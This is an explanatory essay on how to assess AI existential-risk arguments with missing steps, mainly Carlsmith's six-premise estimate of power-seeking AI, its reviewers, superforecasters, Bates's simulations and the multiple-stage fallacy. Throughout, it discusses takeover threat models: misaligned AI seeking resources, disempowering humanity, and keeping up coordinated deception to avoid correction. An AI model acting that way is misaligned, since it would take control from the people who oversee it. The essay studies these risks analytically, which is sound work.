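# How to evaluate AI risk arguments that contain unspecified intermediate steps

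## What an unspecified step is

AI risk arguments are arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 2023, hundreds of scientists, AI developers and public figures signed a warning that AI could lead to human extinction. Many people answer such warnings with "But how?", as Critch and Tsimerman note in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

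An unspecified step is a premise, mechanism or probability that an argument needs but its author has not supplied. Such gaps occur in arguments both for and against worrying about AI risk.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing one. The number is often less precise than it looks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, at 50%, based on an interview in which he called himself "kind of 50-50" on whether humanity would find a good way forward. Hinton has also said that he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. A reader who sees only the percentages cannot tell that the 10% is for extinction by a certain date and the 50% is for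 how things turn out in general.

### The argument in outline

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, set out its case in *The Problem* (August 2025). Its main claims are below, each with a question a reader could ask about it.

1. AI progress will not stop at human level. Systems about as capable as people will probably lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at everything. *How quickly, and what happens in between?*
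2. A superintelligence will very likely be goal-oriented, because nobody can finish long and difficult tasks without steering persistently towards an outcome. *How likely is "very likely"?*
3. It will very likely have the wrong goals. Developers shape an AI's behaviour through training and have no reliable way to choose the goals that form inside it. *How likely, and how wrong?*
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would seek resources and control, would treat people as obstacles, and would be able to wipe them out. *By what means?*

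A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and a fast takeoff takes months or less. Critics have complained that MIRI skips steps in its arguments about takeoff.

Two general theses support the claims about goals, and *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) treats both as central to views of this sort. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent system may have goals that people would not approve of. The instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any final goal gives a system reason to keep itself running and to gather resources.

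MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively. They don't give a probability for any of the four claims.

Other writers divide the same reasoning differently. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) present it in five steps, one of which is recursive self-improvement, the process in which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself. MIRI includes that in its first claim. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has a separate claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. The number of steps is therefore partly the writer's choice, and a reader who says a step is missing should be able to name the missing claim.

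### Four kinds of gap

Sometimes the unspecified step is a premise that the speaker relies on but never states. According to a popular argument against AI risk, people can prevent a catastrophe because a dangerous superintelligence could arise only after humanity had passed several checkpoints, such as deciding to build it or giving it access to weapons, and people can intervene at each one. Swoboda and colleagues think the decision whether to build is the most promising checkpoint, but they find that intervening there depends on two unstated premises. People would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and they would have to cooperate to stop everyone from building it. Both premises are open to doubt, since new abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

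Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to write out unstated premises on a much larger scale. The models summarised what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and early 2026, then split each summary into conclusions and premises. Where the stated premises were not enough to support the conclusion, the models supplied the missing ones, on the assumption that the speaker meant the argument to be coherent.

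Unstated premises differ in how much they matter to an argument. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, because doing so would amount to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. He leaves unstated that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. Few people would dispute that premise. They could dispute his comparison of controlling a superintelligence to keeping software free of bugs, but he makes that comparison openly. The investor Marc Andreessen concludes that arguments about AI destroying humanity are unfounded speculation. He states that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, but leaves unstated that the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary. That premise is the point in dispute, since MIRI regards extinction as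 the default outcome of building superintelligence.

Of the 1,943 conclusions in the corpus, 76% rested on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left out 5% of their forecasts, compared with 32% of their causal claims, 40% of their definitions and 43% of their value judgements. Optimists and pessimists left out similar shares once Koçak and colleagues allowed for topic and type of speaker. These figures need some caution because the models worked from summaries, so a premise that a speaker voiced but the summary dropped would count as unstated. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 reconstructed arguments without reservation, but they also worked from the summaries.

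An argument can also include an outcome without an explanation of how it would come about. MIRI's claim that a superintelligence could destroy humanity is the obvious example. MIRI gives general reasons, such as speed of thought and the ability to invent new technology, and holds that nobody can predict the specifics today. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls the underlying difficulty "Vingean uncertainty" and illustrates it with the chess computer Deep Blue. A spectator who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves would play as well as it did.

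Critch and Tsimerman wrote their taxonomy to fill this gap. They sort every possible case of AI killing all or nearly all humans into five categories, according to whether the killing was intended by a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself or nobody. The categories cover every case by definition, so they don't show how likely any case is. The scenarios add an account of how the deaths could happen. In one, robots acquire legal rights and come to dominate the economy and the electorate, landowners find solar panels more profitable than crops, and most people starve although nobody set out to kill them. This raises new questions about how likely each stage is, starting with whether governments would give robots the vote.

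A less obvious gap occurs when a word changes meaning between premises. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises but argue that the first uses "intelligence" to mean general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, while the second uses it to mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. A system with general intelligence, they argue, could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do. A system with only instrumental intelligence might never become a threat, much as a superhuman chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. If they are right, no single sense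 of the word makes both premises true, so the conclusion does not follow.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. An AI that reflects on its goals needs a standard for comparing them, and that standard is its present goal. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers protecting ecosystems instead. It would ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and in most situations it would keep its original goal. Häggström leaves some questions open, including what would follow if some moral truths hold regardless of what an agent wants.

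Other terms also shift in meaning. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on an effective altruism discussion site, accuses advocates of moving from the claim that a clever AI could in theory have almost any motive to the claim that there is a substantial chance of an unfriendly one. The first claim is easy to defend, but no particular probability follows from it. Swoboda and colleagues found writers on both sides using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably.

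Finally, a step may be clear and still lack a probability. In "AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists" (2021), as summarised by *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Alex Flint argues that highly capable AI is likely this century, that rapid shifts in power have historically brought existential danger, that uncoordinated deployment for profit increases the risk, and that prudence therefore demands precaution. A reader can accept all of this and still not know whether uncoordinated deployment increases the risk slightly or by half. Omitting the probability is defensible because, as *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* points out, data on unprecedented risks are scarce and unreliable.

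### How probabilities combine

Decomposition means splitting an event into parts, giving each part a probability and combining the probabilities. People mostly use two rules to do this for AI risk.

Suppose that a catastrophe requires three things: people build a superintelligence (A), it is misaligned (B), and it takes control (C). The chain rule gives the probability of all three:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

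"P(B given A)" is a conditional probability, the probability of B if A has happened. Multiplying the invented values 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 gives 0.28. Out of 100 possible futures, 80 contain a superintelligence, 56 of those contain a misaligned one, and it takes control in 28 of those 56.

The 0.5 for C assumes A and B. Someone estimating C without that assumption might reasonably say 30%, since in many futures there is no superintelligence to take control of anything. Multiplying by 0.3 instead of 0.5 would give about 17%, which is wrong because the first two factors already account for those futures.

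The other rule applies to alternatives. Suppose three routes lead to catastrophe, each with a probability of 20%. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the chance of catastrophe is about 49%. If they coincide, so that the same futures contain all three, the total is 20%. If they exclude one another, the chances add up to 60%. Someone who lists three routes at 20% each has not given a total, because the relation between the routes is also a step that needs specifying.

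An argument is conjunctive if the outcome occurs only when all of several conditions hold, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. The outcome of a conjunctive argument can be no more likely than its least likely condition, while the outcome of a disjunctive argument must be at least as likely as its most likely condition. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* cites philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-condition argument as a conjunctive example, and adds that real disasters can mix the two forms. For example, a disaster might be caused either by A and B together or by C alone. Omitting a condition from a conjunctive argument tends to make the risk estimate too high, and omitting one from a disjunctive argument tends to make it too low.

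The chain rule also shows how likely MIRI's four claims would have to be to support its 90% figure if extinction required all of them. If each claim is 90% likely given the ones before it, the probability of all four is only about 66%. To reach 90% overall, they would have to average a little over 97% each. This does not show that 90% is too high, because MIRI does not present its figure as a product of this kind, and other routes to extinction would add to the total. But the phrase "very likely" is too imprecise for a reader to derive 90% from it.

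### What a gap does to a conclusion

An argument with a gap may still have a true conclusion, and someone may be able to fill the gap, as Häggström tries to do for the two senses of intelligence. If a missing premise were enough to refute a position, the checkpoints argument would fail along with the arguments it is meant to answer, and the reader would have no reason to believe either that AI will destroy humanity or that people will stop it in time.

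A reader also cannot ignore the missing step. In the example with three conditions, leaving out C has the same effect as giving it a probability of 1, which doubles the estimate from 28% to 56% without any argument for the change. A reader who knows only the first two values can conclude only that the result is between 0 and 56%.

How much that range matters depends on the argument's conclusion. If the conclusion is only that the risk exceeds 1% and so deserves precautions, which is close to Flint's position, C needs a probability of about 2%. Even a sceptic might grant that without hearing how a takeover would happen. To conclude that catastrophe is more likely than not, C needs a probability of almost 90%, and the person making the claim should explain why it would be so high.

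## Estimating risk by multiplying the steps

One way to deal with missing probabilities is to write out every step and estimate the probability of each. The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds AI safety work. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%.

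### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS ("advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware") systems. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make plans and carry them out, and they understand reasonably accurately what gaining power over people would let them do.

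Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true, so the chain rule applies.

| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
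| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The incentives premise could fail if, for instance, collections of specialised systems could do most of the tasks that seem to need an APS system. Carlsmith gives the alignment difficulty premise less than even odds, partly because a system needs to behave well only in the situations it will meet, and partly because he expects testing to reveal many problems before release. On disempowerment, he points out that $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is very far from humanity losing control of its future. But if people had let AI do that much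 damage, they would probably have ignored earlier warnings, and he is not confident that they would do better afterwards.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note has no new values for the premises, so a reader cannot tell which of them changed.

### What the numbers make visible

Carlsmith prefers rough numbers to phrases such as "significant risk" because he thinks numbers make disagreement more productive. The responses to his draft support this view. Open Philanthropy asked outside readers for their own probabilities for the premises, and Carlsmith published twelve of the responses in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), adding some of them later.

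One of the twelve, Leopold Aschenbrenner, put the total at 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's. They gave identical values for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, but Aschenbrenner gave lower ones for timelines (25% against Carlsmith's 65%), disempowerment (20% against 40%) and catastrophe (50% against 95%). Those differences divide the total by 2.6, 2 and 1.9, which together account for the factor of ten, so a debate between the two could start with these three steps. Aschenbrenner expected APS systems to take longer to arrive. He thought people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily unless capabilities jumped suddenly or the systems kept up a coordinated deception. He also thought AI systems that did escape control might have values only slightly different from ours, or better ones.

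People can also agree on a total for opposite reasons. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both arrived at 2%. Wallace gave the timelines premise 10%, but thought high-impact failures 95% likely if the earlier premises held. The engineer gave timelines 90% and high-impact failures 10%. If both learned that APS systems had become feasible and kept their other estimates, Wallace's total would rise to about 17%, while the engineer's would stay between 2% and 3%.

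Changing the probability of one premise changes the total in proportion. Someone who accepts all of Carlsmith's values except disempowerment, and thinks that 80% likely instead of 40%, gets a total of about 10%. Raising catastrophe from 95% to 100% adds less than a third of a percentage point. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment have the lowest values, so raising either one can increase the total the most. If either were certain, the total would be about 13%, the highest that changing a single premise can produce. Lowering any one premise far enough would bring the total close to zero.

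Carlsmith tried this with all the premises at once. The product was about 0.1% with low-end values and about 40% with high-end values. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. The 5% figure is therefore more useful as a record of what one careful person thought about each premise in 2021 than as a measurement.

### What the product leaves out

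A list of premises with a probability for each can look complete but leave a good deal unspecified. The disempowerment premise is the clearest example. To get from causing $1 trillion of damage to having permanent control, AI systems would need some combination of computing power, money, secrecy, hacking skill, control of factories or weapons, and people willing to work for them. Carlsmith discusses all of these and warns that real scenarios would probably involve mechanisms nobody can anticipate, but gives the whole premise a single probability of 40%. A forecaster who split the premise into smaller ones might find that it requires more than it seemed to, or that AI systems would have so many ways to gain power that 40% is too low.

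The product also omits catastrophes that could happen even if some of the six premises were false. A developer might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so, or release a dangerous one by accident. Less capable systems might seek power too. Carlsmith therefore calls his estimates lower bounds and says he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises. His estimates exclude other kinds of AI catastrophe, such as people using AI to seize power.

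The probability that all six premises are true cannot exceed the total risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, because the premises describe only some of the ways it could happen. But 5% is a lower bound on the total risk only if the six values are right. If the true probability of disempowerment, given the earlier premises, is 5% rather than 40%, the product falls to about 0.6%, and the total risk could be well below 5%.

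Carlsmith addresses the objection that multiplying the probabilities of many premises gives answers that are too low. He accepts that people may fail to imagine the earlier premises being true when judging a later one, and that reluctance to give very high probabilities would lower the total with each premise added. He replies that using few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things the conclusion requires. Finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and some events do depend on many conditions.

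Carlsmith also tested whether the form of the argument affected his answer. An appendix to his report uses three claims: APS systems are feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (35%), and unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe by disempowering people (20%). The 35% is lower than the corresponding 40% in the long version because it no longer assumes strong incentives. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* uses four claims.

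The three numbers multiply to 4.6%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. Strictly, this is inconsistent with the long version. Whenever all six premises hold, these three also hold, so the short version should give at least 5.1%. The mismatch is trivial compared with a range of 0.1% to 40%, but it arose even though he was trying to be consistent.

The appendix then turns the argument round, so that each premise describes a way for things to go well. There is a 35% chance that APS systems are not feasible by 2070. If they are feasible, there is a 65% chance that safe ones are not much harder to build. If they are much harder, there is still an 80% chance that no catastrophe follows. Any one of these is enough for safety, so the chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe is:

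0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80) ≈ 0.95

The two versions are arithmetically equivalent, but they may affect an estimator differently. Someone who dislikes giving high probabilities will tend to underestimate the risk when the premises describe things going wrong, and to overestimate it when they describe things going right. Comparing the two versions can reveal that habit. Carlsmith doubted that the comparison helped him much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

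Two of his doubts aren't about any particular premise. He thinks detailed pictures of the future like this one generally turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. Also, most of the people he talks to about AI risk are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. He tried to adjust his numbers for both doubts but doesn't say by how much.

### Reviewers and superforecasters

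The twelve reviewers' totals ranged from 0.00002% (about one in five million) to more than 77%. Six were 2% or lower, and three were 30% or higher. Writing out the premises evidently did not bring the reviewers close to agreement.

The lowest total came from the philosopher David Thorstad, almost entirely because he put alignment difficulty at 0.1% and disempowerment at 0.5%. With Carlsmith's 40% for each of those, Thorstad's total would be 0.7%. Some readers found his figure absurd. A commenter on the LessWrong post of the reviews wondered whether forecasters should hesitate more over very low values in a chain than over very high ones. An unjustified low value distorts the result far more, because a value of 0.1% caps the product at 0.1% regardless of the other premises, while a value of 99.9% leaves it almost unchanged.

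Near the other end, Daniel Kokotajlo gave an overall risk of 65%, although his six values multiply to only 44%. Reviewers could give a total that differed from the product of their values, and Kokotajlo was among those who distrusted the multiplication. Nate Soares of MIRI gave the highest total. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he agreed that the risk is at least 5% but called that number much too low. He also thought the argument should list what survival requires rather than what catastrophe requires.

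Carlsmith's reviewers mostly had some prior interest in AI or existential risk. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Carlsmith described the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The superforecasters first worked alone, answering almost the same survey as the reviewers, plus a question about whether multiplying their answers gave a different probability from the one they would have given directly. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform and could revise their answers until a final round in May 2023. The published figures are medians of everyone's last forecasts.

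They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument, giving 80% for timelines, 90% for incentives and 58% for alignment difficulty. They were much more optimistic about the second half, giving 25% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe. They expected people to build powerful AI that is hard to make safe, but also to contain it. The largest gap was over disempowerment, where their estimate was an eighth of his.

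Their median for the whole argument was 1%, but their six medians multiply to only 0.2%. The median of a group's products can differ from the product of its medians, so this gap does not necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two steps. Ann gives 10% and 10%, Ben gives 10% and 90%, and Cara gives 90% and 10%. Their products are 1%, 9% and 9%, so the median product is 9%. But the median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%. Ben and Cara each give a low value for only one step, but the median is low for both steps.

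The superforecasters also answered a separate question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what people can. If AGI arrives by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, so the two answers together imply a risk of about 2.4% from such systems. That is higher than 1% by 2070 but compatible with it, because it covers another 130 years. It is harder to understand why they thought APS systems were twice as likely as AGI by 2070. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith wondered whether they differ by that much.

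He moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates and did not publish a new total. He found their written arguments mostly unpersuasive, and their record on questions about the distant future is less established than their record on short-term ones. He also regarded the last premise, about catastrophe, as largely a matter of ethics, where forecasting skill is less relevant. Even with his 95% for that premise in place of their 40%, their medians would multiply to only 0.5%.

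### Using ranges instead of single numbers

All these estimates multiply single values, even though the people who gave those values were often very unsure of them. Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, argued in *"Dissolving" AI Risk* that ignoring this uncertainty makes the risk look much higher than it is. Bates wrote the essay for a contest in which the Future Fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. Bates was also among the winners of a similar Open Philanthropy contest in 2023.

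Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's premises but took the invention of AGI as given, dropped the 2070 deadline, and added a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately tell an AI to do something catastrophic. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%.

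Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random respondent's answer for the first step, another random respondent's answer for the second and so on, and multiplied the answers together. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates summarised the products as a best estimate of 1.6%.

A smaller case shows why the results bunch at the low end. Suppose that a catastrophe needs two steps, and that for each step the values 10%, 50% and 90% are equally plausible. There are nine possible products:

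| | Second step 10% | Second step 50% | Second step 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First step 10%** | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| **First step 50%** | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| **First step 90%** | 9% | 45% | 81% |

Using the middle value for both steps gives 25%, and the mean of all nine products is also 25%. But five of the nine are below 10%, and the median is 9%. A high value for one step doesn't offset a low value for the other, because changing a step from 50% to 10% divides the product by five, while changing it from 50% to 90% less than doubles it. The few high products pull the mean well above the median. The twelve reviewers' totals are skewed the same way, with a median of about 3% and a mean of about 17%.

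Bates got 1.6% by taking the geometric mean of the odds from the simulations, rather than the mean or median. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. Forecasters often use this method to combine different people's estimates. For the nine products in the table, it gives about 16%. The ordinary mean of the simulations is about 9.7%.

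Much of the discussion under the forum version of the essay was about which of those two numbers should be called the risk. Anyone who treats the simulations as possible worlds has to use the ordinary mean. A person who thinks there is a 40% chance that a candidate's probability of winning is 70%, and a 60% chance that it is 45%, should believe that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The same reasoning applies to the essay's own results. In the forum version, 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points (0.076 × 0.35) to the overall risk, which is more than 1.6%.

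The choice also affects decisions. Suppose a bet pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose, and your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Your overall chance is 25%, so the bet gains you $5 on average and is worth taking. If you used the geometric mean of the odds instead, you would estimate your chance at about 9% and refuse the bet.

Bates borrowed the simulation method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humanity has seen no sign of aliens. Their problem differed from his because the average of a count can mislead people about whether the count is zero. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contains ten billion alien civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance of seeing nobody. If a coin toss instead decided whether the risk of extinction is 3% or 33%, the chance of extinction would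 be 18%, and that average is all a person needs to bet on the outcome.

Bates replied that 1.6% and 9.7% are both summaries, that the preference for the geometric mean was weak, and that the spread was the real finding. The spread can be useful. Suppose a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, and the owner then learns that the risk is 50% if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and about 1% if he didn't. The owner should find out who did the wiring before spending money on precautions. Similarly, Bates wanted funders to spend more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, and suggested starting with whether people could contain a misaligned AI. That advice does not depend on 1.6% being the right summary, but it assumes that somebody could find out in time.

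Another problem is that the simulations treat the steps as unrelated. Suppose a pessimist gives 90% for each of two steps and an optimist gives 10% for each. Their totals are 81% and 1%, with a mean of 41%. Mixing their answers at random also produces combinations of 90% and 10%, which neither of them believes, and the mean drops to 25%. The essay concedes that the method handles related steps badly. Nearly all the respondents had themselves put the risk above 1.6%. Bates did not count this against the result, arguing that people who had estimated the number of alien civilisations had overlooked the same statistical effect.

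The headline estimate of 1.6% also depends on a few extreme answers. It rose to about 7% when Bates removed extreme responses, including the lowest tenth for each step. Most of the very low-risk worlds therefore came from a small number of people, and a reader would want to know whether they had good reasons or answered carelessly.

Finally, Bates mostly varied the probabilities and made few changes to the model's structure. Merging some steps, leaving four, made little difference to the 1.6%, but the model still required every step to happen, so putting a range on each step could not account for a catastrophe that bypassed them. Bates had found no other published model of AI risk with a probability for every step, and agreed in the discussion that the chance of something going badly wrong after the invention of AGI is substantially higher than 1.6%.

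## The multiple-stage fallacy

Carlsmith and Bates both reached their estimates by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks people should avoid this method altogether. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), he argues that anyone can make almost any event look improbable by listing enough stages, guessing a probability for each and multiplying them. People now often cite this fallacy in reply to low estimates of AI risk. One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* guessed that it was why they disagreed with Carlsmith's 5% estimate.

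### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the founder of the election-forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Fortune (2016) recalls that Silver and his team compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, whose earlier campaigns had failed. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of Yudkowsky's argument, lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to survive: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%.

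Trump's win does not prove Silver's 2% estimate wrong, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Yudkowsky has better evidence from partway through the race. By March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. By Silver's numbers, he then had a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, put it at 74%.

Silver had begun to move away from his numbers before then. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes his later estimates, which rose from 5% in September to about 7% in early December and 12% or 13% in early January. Nobody had voted by early January, so at least four of the six stages were still ahead. Four stages at 50% each would have given Trump about a 6% chance.

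Silver later blamed the early forecasts mostly on the lack of a statistical model. In a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), he wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. To get 15% from six stages, each would need a probability of about 73%. That is a modest-looking increase from 50% per stage, but it raises the final estimate nearly tenfold.

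### Why the product comes out too low

Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people don't adjust their probabilities for the later stages enough when they assume the earlier ones succeeded. Success at the earlier stages is evidence about what sort of world this is, so it should change the later probabilities. He suspects that Silver imagined the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, rather than a Trump who had already won several states.

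Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that one in ten early front-runners is a strong candidate, who passes each stage with a probability of 90%, and that the others are weak and pass each with a probability of 40%. A front-runner's chance of passing the first stage is then 45% (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4). Using 45% for all six stages gives a 0.8% chance of the nomination. The correct figure is:

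(0.1 × 0.9⁶) + (0.9 × 0.4⁶) ≈ 5.7%

That is about seven times higher, because weak candidates mostly drop out early. Anyone who has passed four stages is 74% likely to be strong and has a 64% chance of passing the remaining two. Multiplying 45% by 45% would give 20%. Silver made roughly this mistake, as the markets showed.

Knowing about the problem doesn't prevent it. Yudkowsky points out that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one.

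The product is also too low if a stage is optional and the forecaster treats it as required. Silver's endgame stage is an example. According to Arbital, Trump collected enough delegates before the convention that he didn't have to win a fight there. Removing that stage would have doubled Silver's estimate to about 3%. Yudkowsky didn't think this error had mattered much to Silver's forecast, although he had often seen it elsewhere.

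Finally, he thinks people favour probabilities near the middle of the range. The market price of 74% in March 2016 implied roughly a 90% chance that Trump would get enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win the convention. Without a market, a forecaster giving those values might have seemed overconfident. But someone who refuses to go above 90% for any stage cannot give more than 53% to an event with six stages, or 35% to an event with ten, even if it is certain to happen. A sceptic who wants a low number therefore has a reason to list more stages.

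### In defence of multiplying

As his worst example, Yudkowsky chose a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology will revive them. Kaufman had estimated his chance of revival by listing about thirty things that could go wrong. Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious".

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answered each charge. He had estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had gone well, as explained in a footnote to the original post. For instance, he thought it fairly unlikely that running a simulation of his brain would cost too much, because a society able to scan it would probably have very cheap computers. He did not think he had left out any important routes. He gave thawing and repairing the body, rather than scanning the brain, less than a 0.1%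 chance because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are so toxic. He was also not looking for a low number. He wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had chosen a probability above which he would sign up.

Kaufman conceded that his first version had too many categories for "other" problems, which together gave a 75% chance of failure, and he later corrected this. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully absorb what they would mean. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post showed how this could affect the cryonics estimate. Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that he would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that did happen, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become popular and well funded, which would also make it more likely that someone would develop the technology for revival. A forecaster would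 need to account for this when estimating each later step.

Kaufman defends the method by arguing that businesses use it successfully. To predict how many visitors to a website will become customers, a company estimates what share will click on an offer, what share of those will fill in a form, and what share of those will pay. If the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%, then 3% of visitors become customers. Kaufman says such estimates do much better than guessing the overall rate directly.

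The comparison is of limited help for AI risk. A company can measure what share of the people who filled in the form went on to pay, so it gets the conditional probability directly from data. There are no past superintelligences from which to measure how often they escape control, so anyone estimating that probability has to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened.

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament where researchers first identified superforecasters, said the top forecasters multiplied stages "all the time". He couldn't recall anyone thinking it inaccurate. This is one person's memory, and tournament questions are mostly about the near future. Still, it counts against Yudkowsky's advice never to use the method, since people with an unusually good record apparently found it useful.

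The chain rule is a theorem, so if every conditional probability is right, their product is right too, however many there are. A low product can be wrong only because an input is wrong or because the list of stages leaves out other routes to the outcome. Silver would have got a sensible answer from the same six stages by giving most of them about 70%. A critic who objects to the multiplication therefore has to identify the bad input or the missing route.

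### Pessimists multiply too

Pessimists about AI can also misuse a list of stages. In a dialogue by Zack Davis, a pessimist called Doomimir argues that AIs will at first be weak enough for people to correct, but later will not be. If two dozen things change in between, he says, engineers would have to solve every resulting problem on the first try, which people cannot do. An optimist called Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy.

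She calculates that if the engineers have a 95% chance of solving each of 24 independent problems, they have only a 29% chance of solving them all. If the true chance of overall success is 90%, a forecaster working from Doomimir's list would have to put each problem at about 99.6% to get that answer, which few people would dare to do. Doomimir calls her question stupid and doesn't answer it.

The estimate depends on whether the problems are independent. Suppose there is a 60% chance that good behaviour in training generally carries over to new situations. If it does, each of the 24 problems has a 99.5% chance of turning out well. If it doesn't, each has an 88% chance. The average for any one problem is still about 95%, but because the problems share a cause, the chance that all 24 turn out well is about 55%, nearly double the estimate for independent problems.

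Simplicia's own comparison is with programs that generate pictures. A sceptic could once have listed hands, birds, composition and colour as separate problems for a program to solve, and concluded that it would never produce art people enjoyed. Programs now produce such art because learning from many images helped with all of these problems at once. But early programs often made grotesque pictures, and developers could keep improving the programs because a bad picture does no harm. The comparison therefore supports her claim that one method can solve many problems together, but it doesn't answer Doomimir's worry about having only one attempt.

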